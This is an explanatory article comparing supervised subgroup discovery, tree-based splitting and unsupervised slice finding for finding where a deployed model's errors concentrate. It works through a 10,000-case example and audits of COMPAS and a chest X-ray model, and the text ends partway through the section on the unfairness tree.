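# Finding where a deployed AI model's failures concentrate: supervised subgroup discovery compared with unsupervised slice finding

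## How a model's failures can concentrate in a group

Subgroup discovery and slice finding are two families of methods for locating the part of a population on which a machine-learning model fails unusually often. Developers usually report a model's performance as a single figure, which can look good even when the model does badly on some of the people it serves. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma et al., 2022) describes a well-known case from radiology, in which some models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays relied on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors typically insert as treatment. These models often failed on patients without a drain, for whom a missed collapse could be life-threatening. Hospital records may not mention drains, so an auditor who sorted the results by age, sex or diagnosis could easily miss this group.

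Knowing where such a group lies can guide how a model is used and improved. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a diagnostic model that does badly on women from rural areas and very well on teenage boys. A clinic might use the model only for the boys while the model's developers collect more data on the women. Finding the group is hard when nobody has named it in advance. Supervised methods use the model's errors, or some other outcome of interest, to form groups from the start. In unsupervised methods, the auditor groups similar cases first and looks at the errors afterwards.

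### Loss, subgroups and slices

The audited model is the deployed one, and it stays fixed throughout. An auditor may fit other models, but only as tools for studying this one. For each case, the auditor has the inputs X, the model's prediction h(X) and the actual outcome Y. The loss L(Y, h(X)) measures how wrong the prediction was for that case. The simplest loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Squared error is more fine-grained. If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of disease and the patient has it, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, whereas the simplest loss, with a 50% cut-off, is 0. A group's loss is the average loss of its members.

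Some common performance measures cannot be calculated for individual cases. *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (Zhang, Gatsonis and Steingrimsson, 2025) gives the example of the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sick person above a randomly chosen healthy one. Computing it requires both sick and healthy people, so it is undefined for a single patient or for a group containing only healthy people. An auditor who cares about the AUC has to compute it separately for every candidate group, and cannot use a method that needs one number per case.

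An attribute is a recorded, readable property of a case, such as age band, sex or type of scanner. A subgroup is the set of cases that satisfy one or more conditions on attributes, for example "female and living in a rural area". Anyone with the records can check which cases belong to it.

Images, sound and free text have no such columns, so auditors usually turn to an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an item, arranged so that similar items lie close together. Items in a region of the embedding space can be treated as a group even if nobody can describe what they share. Below, "slice" mainly means a set of similar cases on which the model does badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any group of examples that share an attribute or characteristic, but they say a good method should find slices that are both underperforming and coherent,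 meaning that a person can recognise the concept that unites the examples.

### Two groups in 10,000 cases

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 cases with known outcomes, and the deployed model gets 1,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 10%. The population contains two non-overlapping groups, P and Q.

| Group | Cases | Errors | Error rate | Share of all cases | Share of all errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
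| P | 2,000 | 320 | 16% | 20% | 32% |
| Q | 200 | 80 | 40% | 2% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 7,800 | 600 | 7.7% | 78% | 60% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

Whether failures concentrate more in P or in Q depends on whether one counts errors or compares error rates. P accounts for nearly a third of all errors. Bringing its error rate down to the average would remove 120 errors, while doing the same for Q would remove 60 (30% of 200). But Q's error rate is 40%, two and a half times P's, so Q is the better group to recheck when doctors' time is limited. A hospital that can have a doctor recheck 200 predictions would catch about 80 errors by rechecking Q, compared with about 32 by rechecking a random 200 from P.

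The last column shows that error counts alone can mislead. Most of the errors (600) fall on people outside both groups, because most people are outside both groups. A group's large share of the errors is a sign of concentration only when it exceeds the group's share of the cases. The ratio of error share to case share is 1.6 for P and 4 for Q.

None of this is visible in the overall accuracy, which would be the same if the model failed on exactly 10% of every group, however one defined the groups.

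### Where the error enters

The groups P and Q are already defined in the table, but an auditor starts with 10,000 rows and has to define the groups. Methods for doing this differ mainly in the stage at which they use the model's errors.

The auditor can use the loss while forming the groups. The auditor tries a condition, looks at the loss among the cases that satisfy it, keeps the condition if the loss is high, and tries adding another. This can find Q even if its members have little in common apart from two or three attributes, provided that somebody recorded those attributes. The shape of a group must be restricted in some way. Otherwise, the "worst group" is just the 1,000 cases that the model got wrong, which has an error rate of 100% and doesn't help predict where the next error will fall. Attribute conditions provide the restriction because a group defined by them contains everyone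 who meets them, including the people the model got right.

An auditor can also form the groups without using the errors. The auditor clusters the cases by similarity, then ranks the clusters by error rate. If the clustering is good, the members of each cluster resemble one another, but the boundaries may not fall where the failures are. If all 200 members of Q land in a cluster with 800 people for whom the model fails at the background rate of 7.7%, the cluster's error rate is about 14%, and Q's 40% error rate looks like a mild problem. If Q is spread evenly over ten clusters of 1,000, each contains only 20 of its members, and Q barely affects their error rates. *Clustering-Based Outcome Models for Clinical Studies* (Vilsmeier, Eibensteiner and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 publications on clustering patients to model a medical outcome. It states that when the outcome isn't used to form the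 clusters, one can expect more uniform outcomes within them only if the groupings among the patients' characteristics happen to match the groupings in the outcome.

A method can also mix similarity and error to a chosen degree. The method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, also called Domino, shows how. It assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden slices, and it looks for the slices that make the data most probable. For one case and one slice, the quantity that counts is

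P(slice) × P(embedding | slice) × [P(true label | slice) × P(model's prediction | slice)]^γ

Domino adds this up over the slices, takes the logarithm and sums over all cases. The auditor sets the exponent γ. At γ = 0 the bracket equals 1 whatever is inside it, so only the embeddings matter and the method is ordinary clustering by similarity. As γ rises, the fit depends more on whether a slice's members also share a true label and a prediction, for instance when all of them have a collapsed lung and the model classified all of them as healthy. A slice of uniformly correct predictions fits just as well, so the auditor still has to compare error rates at the end. *AIA²* (2026), a paper on making models robust across subgroups, argues for combining inputs and predictions because clustering on inputs alone ignores how the model behaves, and clustering on predictions alone groups unrelated inputs.

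There are four main competing approaches. Supervised subgroup discovery searches combinations of attribute conditions for subgroups in which the loss is unusual; the subgroups may overlap and need not cover the whole population. Tree methods such as that of Zhang and colleagues divide the whole population into non-overlapping groups, choosing each split to make the model's performance differ between the two sides. Supervised clustering groups cases so that a response can be modelled well within each group. Unsupervised slice finding groups cases by similarity, without using the loss, and then ranks the groups by error.

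In supervised clustering, the response variable is often a real outcome, and the grouping need not involve the deployed model. The University of Duisburg-Essen (2026) tested its method CluBS on 211 real and synthetic datasets and reported that it frequently found behaviours in the real data that several functions described more accurately than one. This is indirect evidence for an audit. A single model could plausibly fail on a group that follows its own rule, but a flexible model may have learned both that rule and the one for the rest of the data, so the auditor has to check whether the deployed model fails there.

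### What "supervised" means

In machine learning generally, supervised learning means learning from examples labelled with the right answer, and clustering is the standard example of learning without such labels. Subgroup discovery falls between the two. *Subgroup Discovery in MOOCs* (Luna, Fardoun and colleagues, 2019), which uses it to describe types of students in online courses, calls it a "supervised descriptive" technique. A target variable guides the search, as in classification, but the result is a set of descriptions rather than a predictor.

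In an audit, the target may be the deployed model's own loss or an outcome in the world, such as survival, that has nothing to do with any model's mistakes. Both kinds of method count as supervised because a response steers the grouping. Vilsmeier and colleagues make the same distinction between "outcome-informed" and "outcome-agnostic" clustering, but they consider the clustering step unsupervised in both because no one supplies the correct cluster for any patient. The disagreement is only about terminology, since they use "unsupervised" to mean that the true groups are unknown, while "supervised clustering" means that a response helped to form the groups.

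Work on discrimination uses "supervised" in yet another sense. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues use "supervised bias detection" to mean comparing known demographic groups. Their "unsupervised" tool uses no demographic data, but it is a hybrid by the test of what steers the grouping, because it decides which cluster to split next by how much the measure of bias varies inside it. The term "subgroup discovery" can also mislead, since some clinical papers apply it to clustering. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) uses "algorithmic subgroup discovery" for the clustering of learned image features, with the audited model's predictions as an additional input. The information used to form the groups is therefore a better guide to what a method does than its name.

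### The origin of subgroup discovery

Subgroup discovery was originally a way to explore databases, not to study deployed models. Given a population and a property of interest, the task is to find subgroups that are as large as possible and in which the property has the most unusual distribution. In *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery*, Gamberger and Lavrač (2002) credit this definition to Willi Klösgen and Stefan Wrobel, and use subgroup discovery to describe patients at high risk of coronary heart disease.

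Klösgen (1996), in *Explora*, presented a discovery system of the same name. Klösgen (1999), in *Experiences with Knowledge Discovery Paradigms*, later described how it worked. The user picked a dependent variable, and the program compared that variable's average or share in subgroups such as "high income persons over 65 years old" with its value in the whole population. The 1999 paper already called this kind of analysis supervised and distinguished it from unsupervised clustering, which Explora did not offer. Wrobel (1997), in *An Algorithm for Multi-relational Discovery of Subgroups*, extended the search from a single table to databases made of several linked tables. In his medical example, patients who had once been treated in a small hospital might be significantly more likely than others to suffer complications. The same search can be used to audit a model if the outcome is a model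 error instead of a complication.

Klösgen and Wrobel both ranked subgroups with a quality function, a score based on size and unusualness, but they weighted the two differently. In the formulas here, n is the number of cases in a subgroup, p is the share of them with the property, and p₀ is the share in the whole population. Wrobel multiplied the subgroup's fraction of the population by p − p₀, and gave a score of zero to any subgroup below a minimum size. For the 10,000 cases above, P scores 0.20 × 0.06 = 0.012 and Q scores 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, so P ranks higher. With a minimum size of 5% of the population, Q would drop out of the results. The score in Klösgen's account uses the square root of the size, √n × (p − p₀), which ranks Q higher, at about 4.2 to P's 2.7.

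Atzmueller's review of the field, *Subgroup Discovery*, treats both as cases of one formula, nᵃ × (p − p₀), with an exponent a between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the formula ignores size and ranks subgroups by rate alone. At a = 1 it ranks them by the number of errors above what the average rate would produce, which is 120 for P and 60 for Q. P is ten times the size of Q, but Q's excess rate is five times that of P, so they score equally where 10ᵃ = 5, at an exponent of about 0.7. Q ranks higher below that exponent and P ranks higher above it. The choice between them depends on whether the auditor wants to remove as many errors as possible or to find the people at greatest risk, so a statistical argument can't settle it. Klösgen left the choice to the user and changed the exponent to suit.

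## Searching combinations of attributes for high error

Supervised subgroup discovery searches a table that lists each case's recorded attributes and the deployed model's loss. Its supporters say that people can read the result and act on it immediately, and that the method searches for errors directly instead of relying on similar cases to fail together.

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) argue in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* that clusters are hard to interpret. The members of a cluster can be similar overall and still differ on most single attributes, so somebody has to read through them and guess what they share. A group defined by a condition such as "sex = female" requires no guessing. When they ran k-means, a basic clustering method, on census records and card transactions, the deployed model did about as well on the average cluster as on the rest of the data. Searches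 over conditions found groups in the same data with clearly higher losses. This shows that similar cases need not fail together, but k-means is a weak baseline, so the result doesn't count against better clustering methods.

In *Subgroup mining for performance analysis of regression models*, Pimentel, Azevedo and Torgo search for rules that describe where a model that predicts numbers makes unusual errors. They compare the whole distribution of errors in a group with the distribution in the full data, so a group can stand out because its errors vary widely even if their average is normal. The rules use only the model's inputs, so a user can check whether one covers a new case before the outcome is known and decide how far to rely on the prediction.

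### Scoring a candidate group

With the loss as the target, the usual quality function is

q = (share of cases)^a × (group error − overall error)

This is the formula from Atzmueller's review, but with a group's share of the population instead of its number of cases. The change doesn't affect the ranking, so Q still ranks higher at an exponent of 0.5 (0.042 against 0.027) and P at an exponent of 1 (0.012 against 0.006).

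The exponent also keeps the search from returning trivial subgroups. At a = 0, a subgroup of one misclassified person scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, higher than both P and Q. At a = 0.5, the same subgroup scores 0.009, too low to be selected.

### From single conditions to combinations

Groups are built from selectors, which are conditions on one attribute, such as "sex = female" or "age from 20 to 29". Joining selectors with "and" gives a conjunction, and each added selector narrows the group. A typical search scores all the single selectors, then the pairs, then the triples.

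The number of candidates grows quickly. Ten attributes with five values each give only 50 selectors, but about 60 million conjunctions if a rule may use any number of attributes. Limiting rules to three conditions cuts this to 16,175. Some methods also allow a set of values for each attribute, such as "age band 1, 2 or 5", which makes the count grow even faster. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, calculate that four attributes with five values each allow about a million such groups.

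Beam search deals with this by extending only the best few candidates at each level, say 20. It is fast, but it can miss a high-error group if none of the conditions that define the group has a high error rate on its own. Suppose a model misclassifies 18% of women at hospital A and 18% of men at hospital B, but only 2% of men at A and 2% of women at B, and that the four combinations are equally common. The error rate is then 10% for women, for men, for A and for B, the same as the overall rate. If other conditions fill the beam, the search drops these four and never tries the pairs.

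An exhaustive search would find both pairs, and it can often avoid most of the work by calculating an upper bound on the scores of narrower groups. Suppose the search is for the two best groups at a = 1 and has already found P and Q. It then reaches a condition that covers 1,000 cases and 50 errors. The best possible group within this one would contain all 50 errors and no correct predictions. It would cover 0.5% of the population and have an error rate of 100%, so it would score 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.0045. This is below Q's 0.006, so the search can skip every combination that includes the condition without missing a better group.

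At a = 0.5 the same bound is √0.005 × 0.90 = 0.064, well above Q's score, so the search has to continue. Pruning therefore saves more time when the auditor prefers large groups. Each quality function needs its own bound, which Siegl and colleagues call an optimistic estimate. They call the estimate tight if some subset of the group's cases would reach it.

Even a complete search can produce a poor list. In *Robust subgroup discovery*, Proença, Grünwald and colleagues (2021) note that the top-ranked subgroups tend to cover the same part of the data with slightly different descriptions, so an auditor who asks for ten groups may get ten descriptions of nearly the same group. One remedy, used by Siegl and colleagues, is to subtract from each group's score the highest score among its broader versions. "Female, rural and over 60" then appears only if it scores better than "female and rural".

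### When the model's ranking is the target

The search described so far needs one loss per case, so it can't use the AUC. Exceptional model mining, which Dennis Leman, Ad Feelders and Arno Knobbe presented in 2008, removes this restriction. It replaces the single target column with a small model, fits that model once to the whole dataset and once to each candidate subgroup, and looks for subgroups where the two fits differ. For example, it could compare the slopes of lines relating dose to recovery and find a subgroup in which a higher dose makes patients worse.

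In 2014 Wouter Duivesteijn and Julia Thaele used this framework to audit classifiers with a method called SCaPE (Soft Classifier Performance Evaluation). SCaPE compares the deployed model's ranking of cases with the true labels. For each sick person in a subgroup, it counts the healthy people in that subgroup whom the model rated as higher risk. If three sick people have 0, 1 and 5 healthy people above them, the subgroup's average ranking loss is 2. The final score is this average minus the average for the whole dataset.

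This score depends heavily on subgroup size. The AUC is the share of sick–healthy pairs that the model orders correctly. If there are no ties, the ranking loss therefore equals the number of healthy people in the subgroup times (1 − AUC). A subgroup with 1,000 healthy people and an excellent AUC of 0.95 has a ranking loss of 50, while one with 20 healthy people and an AUC of 0.5, no better than chance, has a loss of 10. SCaPE would rank the first subgroup as far worse, and it has no setting that lets the auditor change this.

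In SubROC, Siegl and colleagues score a subgroup by how far its AUC falls below the AUC of the whole dataset. They multiply this difference by the subgroup's size raised to a power α, and by the ratio of its smaller class to its larger one raised to a power β. The user sets α and β. This second weight reaches its maximum of 1 when the subgroup has as many sick people as healthy ones.

Both weights counter the search's tendency to favor subgroups whose AUC is low by chance. In a subgroup of one sick person and 19 healthy ones, the AUC depends entirely on where the sick person falls in the ranking, and it is 0 if that person comes last. On a large census dataset, the top five groups under the unweighted score had 25 members on average, barely more than the minimum of 20, and their AUC was 0.95 below the overall figure. With both weights set to 1, and with the redundancy adjustment and a significance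 filter applied, the top five averaged 6,753 members and an AUC shortfall of 0.05. This shortfall is much smaller, but because it covers thousands of people, it is far more likely to be a real property of the model.

Siegl and colleagues also derived upper bounds for these scores. For the AUC alone, the bound is very loose, because any subgroup with one wrongly ordered pair contains a subset, that pair, with an AUC of 0. The weights make the bound more useful, because a subgroup with, for example, 5 sick and 500 healthy people can't contain a subset that is both large and balanced. At α = β = 1, the highest possible weight for a subset of this subgroup is 10, for 5 sick and 5 healthy people.

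For the AUC, pruning sped up the search most on the census data, cutting it from about 20 hours to about 12 minutes, or 101 times faster. But that search used the unweighted score, which tends to return tiny groups. With both weights at 1, pruning made the search 6.4 times faster, and with both at 0.1 it made no difference to the speed. The bound for SCaPE's ranking loss worked better, making searches about 18 to 23 times faster on the census data at every weighting and up to 539 times faster on a credit dataset. On the smallest dataset, calculating the bounds usually took more time than it saved.

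### Slice Finder, SliceLine and H-DivExplorer

Database researchers developed similar searches for debugging models. They call the groups slices, but these are defined by readable conditions, so they are subgroups in the sense used here.

Slice Finder, the tool of Chung and colleagues, does away with the weighted score. They argue that users can't easily tell how much size should count against loss. Instead, a slice has to pass two tests. Its average loss must be significantly higher than that of all other cases by Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The difference must also be large enough, as measured by the effect size:

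effect size = √2 × (loss in the slice − loss elsewhere) / √(variance in the slice + variance elsewhere)

Slice Finder ranks passing slices by number of conditions, fewest first, and then by size, largest first. With a loss of 1 for each error, P has an effect size of about 0.23 and Q about 0.76. At a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used in several experiments, only Q qualifies. At 0.2 both qualify, and P comes first if the two have the same number of conditions. The user therefore still chooses between P and Q, but by setting a threshold instead of an exponent.

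Chung and colleagues tried two search methods. One trains a decision tree to separate the model's errors from its correct predictions and takes the slices from its branches. The other searches the lattice, a network that links each conjunction of conditions to those with one more condition. The tree can't return overlapping slices, and on the census data it soon produced long rules, including one that covered just five people. The lattice search returned five slices with one condition each. The largest contained 14,065 married people, out of about 30,000 people in the dataset, and had an effect size of 0.58.

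That result also shows a drawback of the method's stopping rule. Once a slice passes both tests, Slice Finder doesn't search within it for smaller slices, and the whole search ends when it has found the number of slices the user asked for. If the model does far worse on a particular group of married people, Slice Finder won't report that group to the auditor.

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object to this rule for the same reason. Their method, also called SliceLine, returns to a single score and guarantees the best slices under it:

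score = α × (slice error / overall error − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases / cases in slice − 1)

The whole dataset always scores 0, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above 0. Q and P nearly tie at α = 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments. Q scores 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 49 = 0.40, and P scores 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.37.

At α = 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as the balanced setting, no slice can score above 0, because it would have to contain more than all of the model's errors. Even at 0.95, a slice needs over 5% of all errors to score above 0. A slice of 100 people with 50 errors, five times the average rate, scores −1.15 and is never returned. An auditor looking for small groups with very high error rates would have to set α closer to 1.

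SliceLine is fast because it combines several bounds. A slice with three conditions lies inside three slices with two conditions each, so it can't have more cases or more total error than any of them. SliceLine uses these limits to bound the slice's score, and skips the slice if the bound is too low or if it has already ruled out any of the three broader slices. On one census dataset, the search took 5.6 seconds with a limit of three conditions, whereas Chung and colleagues had reported over 100 seconds for Slice Finder on the same data, though on different hardware. On a cluster of computers, SliceLine searched 192 million advertising records in under 45 minutes, going up to six conditions. But the guarantee holds only up to the chosen number of conditions, and on three datasets with very many or strongly correlated columns, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four.

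Both methods require the user to cut numerical attributes into bands beforehand, and a bad cut can hide a group. Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro (2023), in *A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery*, illustrate this with COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Their data cover 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whom ProPublica journalists followed up. Pastor and colleagues count a score of 8 or more out of 10 as a prediction of reoffending. The false-positive rate, the share of people flagged among those who did not reoffend, is 8.8% overall. It is 21.9% for defendants with more than 3 prior offences and 38.4% for those with more than 8. However, the higher cut-off hides the errors among young defendants, because only about 1% of all defendants are under 27 and have more than 8 prior offences, too few to meet a minimum group size of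 5%. The group under 27 with more than 3 prior offences is just large enough, and its false-positive rate is 37.7%.

Their method, H-DivExplorer, keeps both cut-offs. It splits each numerical attribute repeatedly, choosing cut-offs that separate high error from low, and lets the search use broad bands for one attribute and narrow bands for another. It builds on an earlier tool, DivExplorer, which takes every group above a minimum size and calculates the difference between its error measure and the overall one. The table shows how many percentage points the worst group's false-positive rate was above the overall rate under three ways of forming the bands.

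| Minimum group size | Bands chosen by hand | Bands chosen by error | Bands at several levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 22.0 | 36.3 | 37.8 |
| 2.5% | 29.2 | 59.0 | 62.1 |
| 1% | 61.8 | 66.2 | 74.5 |

At the two larger sizes, nearly all of the improvement came from using the errors to choose the cut-offs. The hierarchy added little at those sizes but mattered more for the smallest groups. The differences would probably shrink on new cases, because the same defendants were used to choose the cut-offs and calculate the rates.

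H-DivExplorer examines more candidates than a search with fixed bands. To shorten the search, Pastor and colleagues propose polarity pruning, which combines only conditions that each raise the error on their own. Pruned searches ran 1.4 to 27.6 times faster on average, depending on the dataset, and almost always found a worst group as extreme as the full search did. Pruning would miss the two-hospital example above, because no single condition there raises the error.

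### The best group at every minimum size

All of these methods require the user to set a trade-off between group size and severity in advance. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the most unusual group among those containing at least a given share of the population, in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*. They measure unusualness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the target has the same distribution in the group as in the whole population and grows as the two distributions differ more.

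Their main theorem assumes that the population divides into a finite number of regions, called atoms, that the target follows one fixed distribution within each atom, and that atoms can be divided at will. Under these assumptions, for every minimum group size there is a best group made up of whole atoms plus at most part of one more. If all the atoms have different distributions, every best group has this form.

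This is because the divergence is convex. If a group contains part of one atom and part of another, we can swap members of one for members of the other while keeping the group's size fixed. Convexity means that the divergence is highest at one end of this range of swaps, where one of the two atoms is either completely in the group or completely out of it.

For example, P, Q and everyone else can be the atoms in the table of 10,000 cases. With a minimum size of 2%, the group with the highest error rate is Q, at 40%. With a minimum of 5%, it is Q plus any 300 members of P, which gives 128 errors in 500 cases, or 25.6%. With a minimum of 22%, it is all of P and Q, at 18.2%. The auditor doesn't need an exponent and can see the full range of options before choosing.

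The theorem also shows a limit of searching for single conjunctions. If Q consists of rural women and P of men over 70, no set of conditions joined by "and" describes exactly the two together. Describing the best group requires an "or", which most subgroup discovery methods exclude to keep the search manageable.

Choosing which whole atoms to include is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case quickly, and Yang and colleagues use a greedy procedure. An audit with a loss of 0 or 1 is easier. An auditor who cares only about high error can add atoms from the highest error rate down until the group is large enough. Finding the atoms is the hard part, and Yang and colleagues estimate them with a decision tree that models the distribution of the target in each leaf.

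In tests on numerical targets in 19 standard datasets, at five minimum group sizes each, the method found the most unusual group in 78 of the 95 combinations. This lead is partly due to the rules of the comparison, because the four competing methods ran with one fixed trade-off and scored 0 whenever they returned no group that was large enough. None of the tests used a deployed model's errors. The method also returns several rules joined by "or", which are harder to read and act on than a single rule.

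### An audit of COMPAS

Zhang and Neill used a supervised search to audit COMPAS itself. Their method, Bias Scan, looks for groups whose predicted risks are systematically too high or too low, rather than groups with many errors. If a model gives everyone in a group a 50% risk and half of them reoffend, it will be wrong about half of the group, but Bias Scan would not flag the group because the predicted risk matches the actual rate.

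The score compares two explanations of the outcomes in a group. One is that the predicted odds are right. The other is that the true odds equal the predicted odds times some constant q. Bias Scan picks the q that fits best and scores the group by the logarithm of how much more probable the outcomes become:

score = log(q) × (number of people who reoffended) − sum of log(1 − p + q × p)

Here p is each person's predicted risk, and the sum runs over the whole group. The score rises with both the size of the group and the strength of the bias, so it needs no separate exponent.

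The search improves the group one attribute at a time. For age band, for example, it holds the other conditions fixed and looks for the best set of bands. Ten bands give 1,023 possible sets, but Zhang and Neill proved that the score has a property that lets the search sort the bands and check only about ten sets. The search repeats this for each attribute until the score stops rising. Repeated runs from different starting points reduce the risk that the result is only a local best. To judge significance, Zhang and Neill simulated outcomes for which the predictions were correct and measured how high a score chance alone could produce.

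COMPAS publishes scores from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities, so Zhang and Neill first fitted a simple model that turned each score into a probability of reoffending within two years. Their scan of ProPublica's 6,172 defendants then found two large groups for which COMPAS scores gave too little weight to criminal history. Among the 1,215 people with more than five prior offences, the predicted rate was 60% and the actual rate 72%. Among the 2,085 with none, the predicted rate was 38% and the actual rate 29%.

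Zhang and Neill added prior offences to their model and scanned again. The scan found 1,101 men under 25 with a predicted rate of 50% and an actual rate of 60%. It also found 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose predicted rate was 38% and actual rate 21%. Both findings concern the improved model, not COMPAS scores alone. The group of women includes only those with scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10, and there is no obvious reason why a real bias would be absent at the scores in between. The evidence for this group is also much weaker, with a p-value of 0.035 compared with one below 0.005 for the young men.

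The scan found no significant racial bias. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS was more likely to wrongly flag Black defendants as high-risk, but the two analyses measured different things. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) extends Bias Scan so that an auditor can compare a protected group with similar people outside it. The new method estimates the prediction or outcome each member of the protected group would have if membership made no difference, then searches for subgroups whose actual predictions or outcomes deviate from these estimates.

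The auditor can compare people with the same outcome or people with the same score. Boxer and colleagues found that COMPAS flagged Black defendants too often among those who had not reoffended, and Black men most of all, but they did not find this bias when they compared defendants with the same score. Both results can be true because, if one group has a higher recorded rate of reoffending, a score that is equally accurate for both groups at every level will tend to put a larger share of that group above the cut-off, including a larger share of its members who never reoffend.

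Pastor and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They searched for false positives, and with fixed, error-guided bands and a minimum group size of 5%, the worst group they found was African-American defendants with nine or more prior offences. A supervised search finds the kind of failure its target measures, so the choice of loss can determine whether a group appears.

### The limits of recorded attributes

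A search over attribute conditions can use only recorded attributes, which is the most serious objection to this method. In the radiology case, no combination of age, sex and diagnosis is equivalent to "has no chest drain". Better pruning or a better score doesn't help, because that condition is not among the candidates.

A recorded attribute may still serve as a partial substitute. If one ward treats most of Q's members, the ward's error rate may be high enough for the search to report it. But the ward's other patients dilute Q's error rate, as they would in a badly placed cluster.

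The attributes don't have to be inputs of the deployed model, since the search needs only the table of attributes and the loss. An auditor who suspects that chest drains affect the model's errors can have a radiologist label them on a few thousand X-rays and add the column. This works only for attributes that somebody has thought of, but it expresses the suspicion as a condition that others can check.

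The other reply is that clustering alone does not solve the problem. If an auditor clusters the same table of age, sex and diagnosis, the clusters contain no information about drains either. Unsupervised methods have an advantage when they can use richer data than the table, such as the X-ray images. If a loan or reoffending score is computed only from a table, the objection applies equally to both approaches. It is a much stronger objection to searching attributes when the model takes images, sound or free text, because the recorded attributes may cover only a small part of what the model responds to.

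## Splitting a population by how well the model performs

A tree places every case in exactly one group, unlike a search over attribute conditions, and its supporters see this as its main advantage. A clinic can place a new patient by answering a few yes-or-no questions and then look up how well the model has performed for similar patients. The tree also shows where the model does well. Zhang and colleagues treat such a tree as a model that predicts how well the deployed model will perform for a given person.

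The drawback is that the tree has to split on one attribute first, and every later group lies on one side of that split. If the tree splits on age first, it divides a failing group of rural women of all ages in two, and each half is harder to detect than the whole group.

### A regression tree fitted to the loss

The simplest version is an ordinary regression tree with the loss as its target. The algorithm starts with all cases in one group and tries every attribute and every cut point. It chooses the split that leaves the losses on each side as close as possible to that side's average, as measured by squared differences. It then repeats the process within each side. For a split into groups of n₁ and n₂ cases out of n, the improvement is

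(n₁ × n₂ / n) × (average loss in group 1 − average loss in group 2)²

Suppose one condition separates P from the rest of the 10,000 cases in the earlier table, and another separates Q. Splitting off P gives an improvement of 9.0 and splitting off Q gives 18.4, so the tree starts with Q. The splitting criterion therefore has a built-in trade-off between size and severity, which for small groups matches an exponent of 0.5 in the quality functions above.

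A tree that keeps splitting will eventually fit noise, so the algorithm grows a large tree and then prunes it. Pruning adds a penalty for each group, and cross-validation sets the size of the penalty by building the tree on part of the data and checking how well it predicts the losses in the rest. Standard software can do all of this once the auditor replaces the outcome column with the loss.

### PASD and measures that no single case has

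Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm, Prediction Accuracy Subgroup Discovery (PASD), can also use the AUC, because it needs only a performance figure for each side of a split and an estimate of its uncertainty:

s = (performance on the left − performance on the right)² / variance of the difference

If the AUC is 0.80 on one side and 0.70 on the other, and the standard error of the difference is 0.04, then s = (0.10 / 0.04)² = 6.25. For a split fixed in advance, s averages about 1 when the model does equally well on both sides.

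PASD also grows a large tree and prunes it. It adds up s over all the splits, subtracts a penalty for each one, and removes the weakest branches first. To choose among the pruned trees, it recalculates s on data it did not use to build them. The default penalty is 4, so pruning rarely leaves a split that reflects no real difference.

Zhang and colleagues tested PASD on 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases each. When the deployed model was equally accurate for everyone, PASD correctly made no split in 97.8% of runs, compared with 95.2% for the regression tree on the loss. When the outcome was noisier for people who had a particular yes-or-no attribute, PASD found the correct two groups in 95.7% of runs.

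PASD did much worse when the deployed model misjudged the effects of two attributes, which created four groups. It recovered the full tree in only about 3% of runs, and the best alternative did so in 7%. The usual mistake was stopping too early. This is a strict test because the expected squared errors in the four groups were 4, 5, 5 and 8, and a difference between 4 and 5 is hard to detect with about 250 cases per group. Lowering the penalty to 2 raised the success rate to 8.6%, but PASD then split on irrelevant attributes in 40% of runs instead of 5%.

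Zhang and colleagues also applied PASD to a model that predicts the risk of lung cancer within six years, using 48,909 people from a US screening trial. Cross-validation divides the data at random, so they repeated the analysis with 1,000 random seeds. In 70% of the repeats, PASD made no split, and the AUC for the whole group was 0.68 on test data. They concluded that the model's performance did not vary much between subgroups. But an auditor who ran the analysis only once would have had a 30% chance of getting a tree with subgroups.

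Specificity is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score correctly classifies as low-risk. On the COMPAS data, the tree chosen most often for specificity used only age and prior offences. Specificity was about 0.9 for people over 37 with at most three prior offences. It was below 0.3 for people with 15 or more prior offences, and for people aged 37 or younger with 7 to 14 prior offences. This agrees with H-DivExplorer's results for false positives.

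### The unfairness tree

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, build a statistical test into every split. They call their method the unfairness tree, but they note that a difference in performance is not necessarily unfair. It measures the discrepancy

δ(z) = E[Y − ŝ | Z = z]

where Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, ŝ is the predicted risk and Z stands for a person's attributes. If a model predicts a 12% risk for a group and 18% of its members die, δ is 0.06 and the model underpredicts. This is the same kind of failure that Bias Scan looks for.

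To test an attribute such as age, the algorithm sorts the patients from youngest to oldest and draws two cumulative curves. One shows the share of predicted deaths up to each age, and the other the share of actual deaths. The test statistic is the largest gap between the curves at any age. Suppose the model predicts 100 deaths and 100 occur, but patients up to age 60 account for 40 of the predicted deaths and only 25 of the actual ones. At age 60, the curves are at 0.40 and 0.25, a gap of 0.15.

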